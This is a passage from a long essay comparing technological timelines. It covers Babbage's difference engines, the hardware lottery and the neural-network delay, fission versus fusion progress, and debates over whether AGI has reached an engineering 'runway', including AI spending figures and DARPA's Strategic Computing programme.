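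The reconstruction also showed that precision mattered more than some historians had thought. Although the builders expected parts from computer-controlled machines to be interchangeable, the engineers had to adjust them by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carry mechanism. Clement's men would have had to do the same fitting, as well as make thousands of parts without modern tools.

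This leaves a better version of the usual explanation, that Victorian workshops could make good enough parts, but only slowly and at great expense. The rebuilding can't test this, because the museum did not use Victorian labour. The museum's costs don't help much either. Swade puts the cost of the engine at just under £300,000, while Tech Monitor reported in 1991 that the whole project had cost £750,000. The firm that drew up the plans for the rebuilding went bankrupt just before signing the contract to build the engine, and the museum hired its two engineers the next day to keep the work going.

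### A cheaper engine with few customers

If the obstacle was the cost of precision, a simpler machine might have avoided it. Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer and publisher, read an article about Babbage's engine by the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner and built one of his own design with his son Edvard. They used hand tools, a primitive lathe and a wooden frame, and finished it in 1843. It was smaller than Babbage's engines and handled shorter numbers, but it worked when they demonstrated it to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

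The Scheutzes built a better version in metal in the 1850s and showed it in London, where Babbage's son Henry drew diagrams to explain it. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought that machine in 1857. The British government ordered a copy for the General Register Office, which used it for part of a set of life-expectancy tables published in 1864. The History of Science Museum's *Imagining AI* (2022) mentions this work as a success for the simpler design. But the machine needed a lot of attention, and the office still did most of its calculations by other means. No real market developed for the machines, and the Scheutzes didn't make their fortune from them.

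Their experience makes it hard to blame everything on Babbage's temper or Clement's bills, because hardly anyone wanted a difference engine even when people could finish, buy and use one.

Careful people could make good tables without Babbage's engine. Lardner argued for the engine on the grounds that tables were full of mistakes, and he had counted about 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes, or more than 90 per volume. But readers could correct acknowledged errors with a pen, and tables improved as people used them and publishers reprinted them. Babbage himself produced a table of logarithms without a machine, put it through nine stages of checking and published it in 1827. According to Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, contemporaries generally thought it the most accurate available, and publishers were still reprinting it in the twentieth century.

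A logarithm never changes, so someone has to calculate a table of logarithms only once. An expensive machine for making tables pays for itself only if people keep needing new tables. Airy, Nils Selander in Sweden and the astronomer Le Verrier in France all rejected the engines as a way of making tables. They were judging a calculator for tables, and they were probably right that it wasn't worth the price. A Knowledge at Wharton review of Swade's book about the project says that the Victorians could have built a computer but lacked the vision to see why they should want one, which seems unfair to these experts.

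Babbage also thought his engines would let mathematicians solve equations by systematic calculation when no formula was known, and in 1822 he correctly predicted that the labour of arithmetic would one day hold back science. Lardner left most of this out of his lectures. Several of the institutes that hosted them had complained that the subject was too hard for their audiences, so Lardner concentrated on the scandal of wrong tables, which made the engine easy to understand but also easy to dismiss.

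### How much each cause explains

Precision matters mainly because it raised the cost. By itself it explains little, since Clement met the standard for some 12,000 parts.

Work stopped in 1833 rather than later because of how the project was managed. With a fixed price, a written agreement and a single workshop, Babbage and Clement might well have finished the calculating section, because they already had nearly all of its parts. *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer*, by Weissberger, reports a 2008 lecture in which Swade listed several such causes, including muddled finances, changes of government, the argument with Clement and Babbage's habit of being rude when he thought he was right.

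Many badly run projects recover if somebody needs the result. Weak demand best explains why nobody resumed the work in the decades after 1842. The parts sat in a workshop, Babbage offered a simpler design in 1852, and the Scheutzes had shown that a cheaper machine worked. British officials could have got a difference engine in several ways if they had thought it would save more than it cost.

The long delay is therefore a poor measure of how hard the engine was to build. Between Babbage's model of 1822 and the museum's calculating section, 169 years passed, but for most of that time nobody was trying to build one. The Scheutzes finished theirs 21 years after Babbage's model, without a government grant on the scale of his. Someone who cites Babbage to argue that AGI could be a century away has to say which of his problems AI developers share. AI developers are not short of money or customers,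 but nobody has a complete design for AGI that only needs building, as Babbage had in his drawings.

### Could anyone have built the Analytical Engine?

The museum's success shows that workshops of the period could make gears of the right quality, and the Analytical Engine would have used similar gears. But the Analytical Engine would have been a much larger machine, and the museum's success doesn't show that it would have run.

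The Analytical Engine would have been much larger than Difference Engine No. 2, whose calculating section has eight columns of 31 number wheels, or 248 in all. Babbage wanted the Analytical Engine to handle 50-digit numbers. A store for only 100 of them would need 5,000 number wheels, about twenty times as many, not counting the mill, the card readers and the control system. Friction, wear and the chance of a jam would all grow with the number of moving parts, and even Difference Engine No. 2 took months to get working.

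Babbage also never settled on a single finished design. He worked out the main principles between 1834 and 1836 and kept revising the plans, on and off, until he died in 1871. He did not seriously try to build a full machine before 1857, and his later efforts were sporadic. In the 1860s he experimented with casting metal under pressure to make large numbers of identical parts cheaply, which suggests that he saw cost as the main difficulty.

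The best physical evidence comes from Babbage's son Henry, who spent years on a calculator based on part of the Analytical Engine's mill. In 1910 it calculated and printed the first 22 multiples of pi to 28 decimal places, with some mistakes. The machine was only a small part of the Analytical Engine and had none of the programming, yet it was still unreliable nearly forty years after Babbage's death.

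Nobody knows whether a government willing to spend as much on a full Analytical Engine as on warships could have got one working in the nineteenth century. Even if it had worked, it would have been very slow. The completed Difference Engine No. 2 produced one result every six seconds, and an electronic computer of the 1940s could do thousands of additions in that time.

### Hooker's hardware lottery

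Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses Babbage's Analytical Engine as an early example in an argument about AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives, so a good idea can look like a failure for decades. She says that Babbage could not complete the Analytical Engine partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough, and that the right technology arrived only during the Second World War.

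Her claim about precision repeats the old explanation, and the rebuilding is evidence against it. Bromley and Wright's measurements show that Babbage's toolmaker could make good enough parts, at least for the difference engine. Babbage barely tried to build the Analytical Engine, so a lack of precision can hardly be why he failed to complete it.

Hooker also wrongly includes the stored program among the ideas that later engineers had to rediscover, though conditional branching does belong on that list. Weissberger's report points out that the Analytical Engine would have kept its instructions on punched cards outside the machine, and the plans made no provision for holding a program in the store.

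Her claim that no continuous path led from Babbage to modern computers is better supported. Collier (1970), in *The Little Engines that Could've*, a doctoral thesis based on Babbage's manuscripts, also found that Babbage had no influence on the machines that followed. One possible exception is a small piece made from leftover parts of the first difference engine, which Henry Babbage sent to Harvard. McGovern, in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine*, says it may have inspired Howard Aiken, who developed the Harvard Mark I calculator. Swade calls the direct influence of Babbage's work on electronic computers "tenuous".

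A weaker version of Hooker's point holds. Hardware contributed to Babbage's failure by keeping each calculation expensive, though it probably didn't make the difference engine impossible. Unlike brass wheels, electronics made calculation so fast and cheap that a general-purpose computer was plainly worth having.

### Why neural networks waited

Hooker's main example is the neural network. The standard way to train one uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed and so how to adjust it. Hooker dates the method's invention to 1963 and its rediscoveries to 1976 and 1988, though it became popular with neural network researchers through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had combined it with convolutional networks, which look for the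 same small patterns all over an image. Yet most AI researchers took little interest in deep networks, those with many layers, until about 2012.

Hooker blames the ordinary processors of the time. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves many small multiplications that don't depend on one another. Those processors were badly suited to this because they handled instructions one after another and fetched numbers through a single channel to memory. Researchers said in the 1980s that networks needed machines that did many calculations at once. Companies and laboratories built some, but they were expensive, many were better suited to rival approaches to AI, and there was no mass market to pay for improvements.

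Graphics processors (GPUs), which were developed for video games, do many simple calculations at once to draw images. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The best-known result of 2012 came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. They trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, using two GPUs for five or six days. Their winning entry in that year's ImageNet contest combined several networks. It failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team.

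Training one of these networks took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A workstation of 1989 that managed 10 million operations per second, which is generous, would have needed:

**5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10⁷ = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years**

So Hooker is clearly right that nobody could have produced the 2012 result with ordinary hardware from the 1980s.

LeCun's team trained a network with multiple layers on an ordinary processor in 1989, so she goes too far when she says this wasn't possible. Their network had three layers between its input and its output, and it learned to read handwritten digits from American envelopes after about three days on a workstation. It misread about 5 percent of new digits. Banks later used similar networks to read cheques. Small networks worked on the hardware of the day, but large ones had to wait for better hardware.

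GPUs alone didn't end the wait either. Hooker cites researchers who ran neural networks on them as early as 2004, eight years before the ImageNet result. One thing still missing in 2004 was the ImageNet dataset, which appeared in 2009 and relied on photographs from the internet and thousands of online workers to label them. A large network trained on a few thousand images tends to memorise them and do badly on new ones. Krizhevsky's team worried about this even with 1.2 million images, so they added altered copies of the pictures and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. They also replaced the usual mathematical function in the network's units with a simpler one, which made the network learn several times faster.

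In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much newer training methods could improve an early neural network. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. Then he applied methods invented since 1989, without enlarging the network or adding training images, and cut its errors by about 60 percent. Adding more images reduced them a little further. So better methods would have helped a lot in 1989, even with a network small enough for the computers of the time. But faster hardware might have led researchers to some of those methods sooner, since Karpathy could test each idea in about 90 seconds while LeCun's team had to wait three days.

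Hinton's explanation in lectures includes all three causes. He says that the labelled data sets of the 1980s were thousands of times too small, that computers were millions of times too slow, and that researchers chose bad starting values for the connections and the wrong function for the units. Hardware was probably the largest cause, because the shortfall was so great and because it slowed the search for methods. But the causes can't be given percentages. If a 1989 laboratory had had modern GPUs but too little data, its network would have quickly memorised the examples.

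Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which is a serious problem for using her argument to make predictions. She discusses capsule networks, a newer design for computer vision that runs poorly on specialised AI chips. They may be a good idea that needs different hardware, as neural networks once did, or they may just not be very good. Supporters of any neglected idea can say that it lost the hardware lottery, and the only convincing way to check is to build the hardware, as the Science Museum did for Babbage's design.

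## Why was the atomic bomb quick and fusion power slow?

British officials dropped Babbage's engine because they had little use for it, but governments badly wanted both the atomic bomb and fusion power. Both rest on nuclear physics that scientists mostly understood by about 1940. The United States tested a bomb less than seven years after chemists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but nobody has yet supplied a grid with electricity from fusion, the merging of light nuclei. Both projects had sound theory and public money, so these can't explain the difference.

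People often compare the fission bomb with the fusion power station. That is unfair, because a bomb has to work only once, for about a millionth of a second. This table compares like with like:

| | Fission | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists identify the reaction | December 1938 | 1934 |
| First bomb | July 1945 | November 1952 |
| Controlled reaction sustains itself, or releases more energy than went into the fuel | December 1942 | December 2022 |
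| Electricity for a grid | June 1954 | not yet |

Fusion bombs came only seven years after fission bombs. The long delay is in controlling fusion.

### From Szilard's idea to the first reactor

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an element released more than one neutron (an uncharged particle found in nuclei) for each neutron it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself and might power a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he suspected that beryllium might be such an element and found little support for a big research project. Beryllium turned out not to work, so he still had no suitable material. That same year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, called hopes of practical atomic power "moonshine".

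The right element was uranium. Enrico Fermi split uranium in 1934 without realising it, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy. In Berlin, just before Christmas 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann recognised what was happening. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up only one in 140 atoms of natural uranium.

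Whether a chain reaction will run depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. Starting from a single fission:

**fissions in generation n = kⁿ**

If k is 0.99, the reaction has almost certainly died out after a thousand generations. If k is 1.01, the thousandth generation contains about 21,000 fissions. Raising k from 0.90 to 0.92 achieves very little, but raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 gives a reaction that grows until something stops it.

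A neutron can fail to cause a fission because it escapes from the uranium or because the uranium or an impurity absorbs it. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 account of the project, explains that a larger mass loses a smaller share of its neutrons through escape. Neutrons escape through the surface, which grows with the square of the radius, but they cause fissions throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. Doubling the radius therefore roughly halves the escape losses relative to production. If the materials are pure enough, builders can reach the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction just by adding more material.

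Fermi's team did this in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite bricks, which slow neutrons down, with lumps of uranium inside many of them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes how they measured the neutron activity as the pile grew. They plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size, and extended the line to predict which layer would bring the pile to that size. The pile reached it at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. On 2 December 1942 it ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt, with a k of 1.0006, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

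Physicists knew from theory what to measure, but not what the values would be. In 1940 they expected that finding out whether a chain reaction would work would take about a year and $100,000. It took two and a half years, and the Nuclear Museum estimates that the pile's materials alone cost about $1 million. Common guesses for the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 to 100 kilograms.

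### Why separating isotopes took most of the effort

A bomb needs a much faster reaction than Fermi's. If each fission caused two more, 81 generations would split about a kilogram of uranium-235 in less than a microsecond, releasing as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. Natural uranium can't do this because the common form, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons, so the project had to extract the rare uranium-235. In 1940, nobody had separated isotopes (forms of one element with different masses) on a large scale for any element but hydrogen. One hydrogen isotope is twice as heavy as the other, but the two main uranium isotopes differ in mass by just over 1 percent and behave identically in chemical reactions.

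One method was to turn uranium into a gas and push it through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 move slightly faster, so more of them get through, but each pass raises their ratio to the heavier ones by at most 0.43 percent. To make uranium that is 90 percent uranium-235, this ratio has to rise about 1,250-fold:

**log(1,250) ÷ log(1.0043) ≈ 1,660 passes**

That is the minimum, assuming perfect barriers. The alternative was plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so it can be extracted with ordinary chemistry, but the project first had to build large reactors.

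Brookings' *the costs of the manhattan project* gives the spending by site up to the end of 1945, which shows where the work was:

| | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Three uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge | 1,005 | 53% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos, which designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Everything else | 237 | 13% |

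Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money went to the separation plants and Hanford, and only 4 percent to the laboratory at Los Alamos. The project paid for several methods at once because nobody knew which would work, and this also protected it against surprises. In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design it had planned, and it had to develop a much harder design in about a year. The United States tested that design on 16 July 1945.

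Generating electricity from fission took longer than building the bomb. The 1945 account compares the gap between a controlled chain reaction and large-scale use to the gap between discovering fire and building a steam locomotive. According to the account, the main obstacle to power stations was running a reactor hot enough to drive an engine efficiently. Soviet engineers connected a small reactor at Obninsk to a grid in June 1954, less than twelve years after Fermi's experiment.

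### Fusion has to stay hot

A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus even at room temperature. Fusion joins two nuclei, which repel each other because both have a positive charge. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and even their nuclei merge often enough to be useful only at around 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and it cools almost at once if it touches a wall.

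A hydrogen bomb gets round this by using a fission bomb to crush and heat the fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that Soviet physicists invented, holds a thin plasma in place with magnetic fields. Other machines use lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. To compare such different machines, physicists use the triple product:

**triple product = density × temperature × confinement time**

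The confinement time measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million degrees. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, should reach 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 20 keV with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. Multiplying these three figures gives 7.4 × 10²¹.

The energy gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. The figures below come from Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). Where the paper gives no triple product, the table shows the product of its values for the three quantities.

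| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| T-3 tokamak, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Alcator C tokamak, US | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | – |
| TFTR tokamak, US | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JET tokamak, Britain | 1997 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| SPARC tokamak, US (projected) | 2027 | 6.2 × 10²¹ | above 1 |
| ITER tokamak, France (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | about 10 |

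JET had a lower triple product than TFTR but a much higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and confinement time can substitute for each other but temperature can't substitute for either, so a very hot plasma can have a high triple product without releasing much energy.

From 1969 to 1995 the best tokamak result rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip has usually grown. At that rate, a tokamak would have reached ITER's projected level in about 2000, but TFTR's record still stood thirty years after it was set. Anyone who had extrapolated the curve in 1995, the way Kurzweil extrapolated progress on the genome, would have been wrong by decades.

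### Energy gain is not electricity

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, was the first to reach a gain (Q) above 1. In December 2022 its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a capsule that released 3.1, a gain of 1.5. In April 2025 it reached a gain of 4.13.

NIF's gain rose from 0.01 in 2013 to 0.03 in 2017 and 0.07 in March 2021, then jumped to 0.69 that August. In the August shot, the helium nuclei that fusion produced heated the surrounding fuel enough for the burning to spread. This is the nearest thing in fusion to k passing 1, and progress was much faster afterwards.

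NIF is still nowhere near producing net electricity. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2, so they are about 0.7 percent efficient. If a power station turned 40 percent of the fusion heat into electricity:

**electricity out ÷ electricity in = 4.13 × 0.007 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01**

A power station built like NIF would get back about 1 percent of the energy it used. NIF's designers built it for weapons research and did not try to make the lasers efficient. With lasers that were 15 percent efficient, the same gain would return about 25 percent, and a station would need a gain of about 17 to break even. It would also have to fire its lasers several times a second, all day.

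Several companies promise fusion electricity soon. Investors in private fusion include Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy Ventures and Peter Thiel's Mithril Capital (Fortune, 2025). Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC and plans a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from 2028. These dates may be too optimistic, since Wurzel and Hsu note that both SPARC and ITER have slipped since 2022. A tokamak that meets its target for gain may still not make a good power station. Wurzel and Hsu call the conditions for gain only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercial (*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, 2021).

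### What slowed fusion down

Fission and fusion developed at different speeds partly because their losses behave differently. As a fission pile grows, it loses a smaller share of the neutrons it produces. Size helps a tokamak too, which is why ITER is so big, but heating a plasma harder makes it lose heat faster. In the formula that tokamak designers commonly use, the confinement time is proportional to heating power raised to the power −0.69, if nothing else changes. Doubling the heating therefore increases the heat stored in the plasma by only about 24 percent (2^0.31 ≈ 1.24). Fermi's team could also add a layer of bricks and measure the result the next morning, whereas a fusion team that needs a bigger tokamak may wait decades for it.

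The formula is a fit to measurements from existing machines, because physicists couldn't calculate from basic laws how turbulence would carry heat out of a plasma. They found many of the problems by building machines. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma, but they withdrew the claim within months, when instabilities turned out to have produced the neutrons they had detected. NIF's computer models predicted success by 2012, but the laboratory needed ten more years. Bomb designers had surprises too, but they could measure k, the basic quantity they cared about, in small experiments and extrapolate.

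Urgency mattered for the bomb. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) reported that explosive fission might dominate warfare within a few years. Scientists in Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union also knew about fission, but only the United States had the money and the safety from attack to build the factories during the war. Gosling finds that the Germans were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, and the Soviet Union first tested one in 1949.

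There is a good case that underfunding was one reason fusion was slow. The World of Weird Things blog post *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) mentions fusion's "shoestring budget". In 1976 the US energy research agency drew up several possible budgets. Planners aimed for a demonstration power plant by about 1990 under the most generous budget and expected no plant at all under the lowest. From the 1980s, actual spending was below even the lowest budget after adjusting for inflation. The triple product also stopped rising when governments stopped building larger tokamaks, which suggests that funding explains much of the stall.

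Lack of money only partly explains fusion's slow progress. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and still missed its target by a decade because the capsules did not behave as the models predicted. ITER has been delayed repeatedly, though it is expected to cost more than €20 billion, which is of the same order as the Manhattan Project after inflation. The 1976 schedules were only plans. More money would have built the next machine sooner, but nobody can know what problems it would have revealed. Even with unlimited money, engineers would still have to show that a reactor can make its own tritium and survive years of neutron damage.

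### Is fusion a counterexample to flight?

Fusion is the obvious counterexample when someone uses the Wright brothers to argue that AGI is near. World of Weird Things repeats the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away and applies it to AGI. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay on birds and brains made the point more carefully by imagining Shorty, the essay's optimist, picking temperature, pressure and control of the plasma as the key variables for fusion and being just as confident as he was about engines.

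The record looks bad for Shorty if the rule is to wait until machines match nature. A tokamak at Princeton was hotter than the centre of the Sun in 1976. By 2017 NIF had also exceeded the pressure at the Sun's centre, but its capsules released only 3 percent of the energy that the lasers delivered. NIF did pass a gain of 1 five years later, so someone who chose temperature and pressure as the measures, and only wanted a demonstration, could claim that the rule worked. But that claim is easy to make in hindsight, and it doesn't help predict the date of a power station.

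Another reader objected that the Sun is the wrong thing to match. Its core produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body, and it shines brightly only because it is enormous. A power station has to produce far more power per cubic metre. Birds were a better guide to aeroplanes because they do roughly what an aeroplane has to do. Brains likewise do what people want from AGI, which is a good reason to think that AI resembles flight more than fusion in this respect.

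Kokotajlo's own defence is weaker. He suggested that control of the plasma is a key variable which the Sun has and reactors lack, so a sensible Shorty wouldn't have predicted fusion soon. But he admitted he didn't know how to measure it. If a forecaster can add an unmeasured variable whenever a technology is late, the rule can't be proved wrong. A sceptic about AI could equally claim that language models lack some key variable besides size and training time.

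He also argued that extra engine power makes an aeroplane easier to control and extra computing power helps AI researchers search for better designs, but extra heat probably doesn't make a plasma easier to control. The reader partly disagreed about fusion, since stronger magnets do help, and doubted that computing power, though it helps people test ideas, can also replace them. Kokotajlo concluded that flight was probably the closer analogy, but said he wasn't sure.

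The forum post *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* argues that AGI is no closer than fusion because it is less well understood. Physicists understand the laws behind fusion and know in detail what a reactor requires, yet fusion power is still many years away. Nobody has comparable laws for AGI. One reply was that physicists use the known laws to work out how hard fusion is and which approaches can't work. Without such laws for intelligence, people should be less certain either that AGI is near or that it is far away, which seems right. The post also gave fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by 2035. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) has already achieved this if the phrase means getting more energy from the fuel capsule than the laser delivered, but nobody has produced net electricity from fusion.

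Another commenter thought AGI would be more like a bomb than a reactor, because it would sustain itself once somebody achieved it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison more precise in 2008, using Fermi's pile. If each improvement in an AI's ability to do AI research leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress sustains itself, and a small change in design could separate a system that stalls from one that improves rapidly. The comparison explains how slow progress could suddenly become fast, but not when. Fermi could predict which layer would make the pile critical because he measured the neutrons every day and knew how the curve would behave at k = 1. AI researchers have no agreed way to measure the equivalent of k. A self-sustaining process would also not be enough to make AI practical, because people need AI they can depend on every day, more like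 a power station than a bomb.

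## How can one tell that only engineering remains?

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when no amount of money could have produced a bomb, but by 1942 the United States could build one with enough funding. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell that AGI research had reached the same point. In the stage after that point, which they call a runway, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, know what questions are left, and could finish the job in a few years with a very large engineering effort.

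Levin and Maas worry that if AI is on a runway, a government that thinks it could sprint to AGI will suspect that its rivals could too, and may start at once, compromising safety. The runway idea is also useful for forecasting, because the atomic bomb project is a poor guide to how fast money can produce AGI unless AI is on a runway.

### Surface area

Levin and Maas suggest that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later the problem had become a set of tasks, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that different teams could work on at the same time.

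The term "surface area" describes how readily a problem divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of ideas that each depend on the one before, so hiring a thousand more scientists won't help much.

They describe three possibilities for AGI. The one they thought most likely in 2020 is that a runway will appear, but only after more basic research. The second is that AI was already on the runway, and a system like GPT-3 needed only more parameters, data and compute. In that case, they wrote, AGI might come with GPT-5 or with GPT-12. (GPT-5 came out in 2025, and few people consider it AGI.) The third is that there is no runway. Progress would continue without a clear plan until somebody had one crucial idea, and existing computers could then run AGI almost immediately.

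Levin and Maas think this last case would be surprising, because the atomic bomb, the Moon landings, the genome and the big physics experiments all took large-scale engineering. That argument is weak because they picked these cases for being huge projects, so the cases were bound to involve large-scale engineering. Their list leaves out public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for this in 1976 that ordinary computers could run.

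### What a sprint would cost

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP. Levin and Maas scale this to about $80 billion a year for the economy of 2020 and compare it with what other big scientific projects cost:

| Project | Years of work counted | Average cost a year | Share of $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO, which detects gravitational waves | 19 | under $33 million | 0.04% |
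| Human Genome Project | 13 | $400 million | 0.5% |
| Large Hadron Collider | about 10 | $475 million | 0.6% |
| ITER | 12 | just under $2 billion | 2.5% |
| International Space Station | 10 | $11–15 billion | 14–19% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because it sets a peak year against averages, but the genome project would still fall far short of Apollo if that were corrected. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to urgency. For example, governments did not think that being first to detect gravitational waves would decide a war.

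They loosely defined a sprint as a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, and thought only a few of the richest governments could pay for one.

### The money came from companies

In 2020 Levin and Maas saw fairly strong evidence in the behaviour of laboratories and investors that AI had not reached the runway, the stage at which only engineering remains. Five technology companies were each spending more than $10 billion a year on research and development, but no AI laboratory had an annual budget of even a few billion dollars, and training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project.

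The budgets have changed greatly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210 billion into capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to reach $720–740 billion for the year. That annual total is over 2 percent of US GDP, which is now roughly $32 trillion. Each of the four companies plans to spend more than 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $130 billion, by itself. Bank of America thinks that spending by the big data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

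Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud computing and for running AI products that people already use, so not all of it is a sprint towards AGI. A single laboratory makes a fairer comparison. Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026) cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which shows $17.5 billion of computing costs in one quarter. At that rate, the company would spend $70 billion a year, close to the $80 billion that Levin and Maas had in mind, though this too includes the cost of serving customers. They were plainly wrong that companies couldn't afford spending on this scale.

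If the lack of money in 2020 was evidence against a runway, the arrival of money since then must be some evidence for one. But it is only weak evidence about AGI if companies would be spending this much anyway. There is good reason to think they would, because a data centre full of paying customers can make money even if AGI never comes. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and that the company says it has more demand for its data centres than it can meet.

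The companies are also watching one another. Levin and Maas expected governments to start all-out projects for fear that a rival would, even if those governments doubted that only engineering remained. Companies can reason the same way, so four enormous budgets aren't four independent judgements about the technology.

Investors seem less sure than the people running the companies. The four lost about $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. This doesn't show that AGI is far away either, because shareholders want to know whether they will get their money back, and a technology can work well while its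 investors lose money.

### A date is not a plan

Laboratories also make bolder claims than they did in 2020. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. That autumn its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates of September 2026 for AI that does research at the level of an intern and March 2028 for AI that does more advanced research. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that systems able to solve the hardest problems of the day seemed more like 80 percent of the way to an AI researcher than 20 percent.

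None of this is the kind of roadmap Levin and Maas were looking for, which would list sub-problems that together add up to AGI. The 80 percent figure has the same problem as the percentages Robin Hanson collected, because nobody knows the total. A date can help people hold a company to its word, but engineers can't use it to work out what to build next.

### Strategic Computing, a false start

Even a detailed roadmap can be wrong. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, began a programme called Strategic Computing, on which it spent just over $1 billion in ten years. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe the programme's goal as machines that would run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

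The plan seemed to set out a clear path to machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, drew a pyramid with chip-making at the bottom, then computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Teams would develop all the layers together and connect them. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, added timelines and three products that the armed services could understand. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists them as a robotic vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. Kahn thought naming applications so early was a fool's errand, according to the Good Science Project, but Washington would pay only for Cooper's version.

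The programme produced useful technology but not machine intelligence. Its speech recognition met or beat the goals of the 1983 plan, the Navy got two working planning systems, and some people credit a logistics program with saving enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the money spent on AI. But the plan relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and researchers couldn't combine the separate techniques into one general system. They also couldn't find a method that reliably turned camera images into an understanding of the scene, so DARPA cancelled the robotic vehicle. It then quietly redirected the effort towards fast computers.

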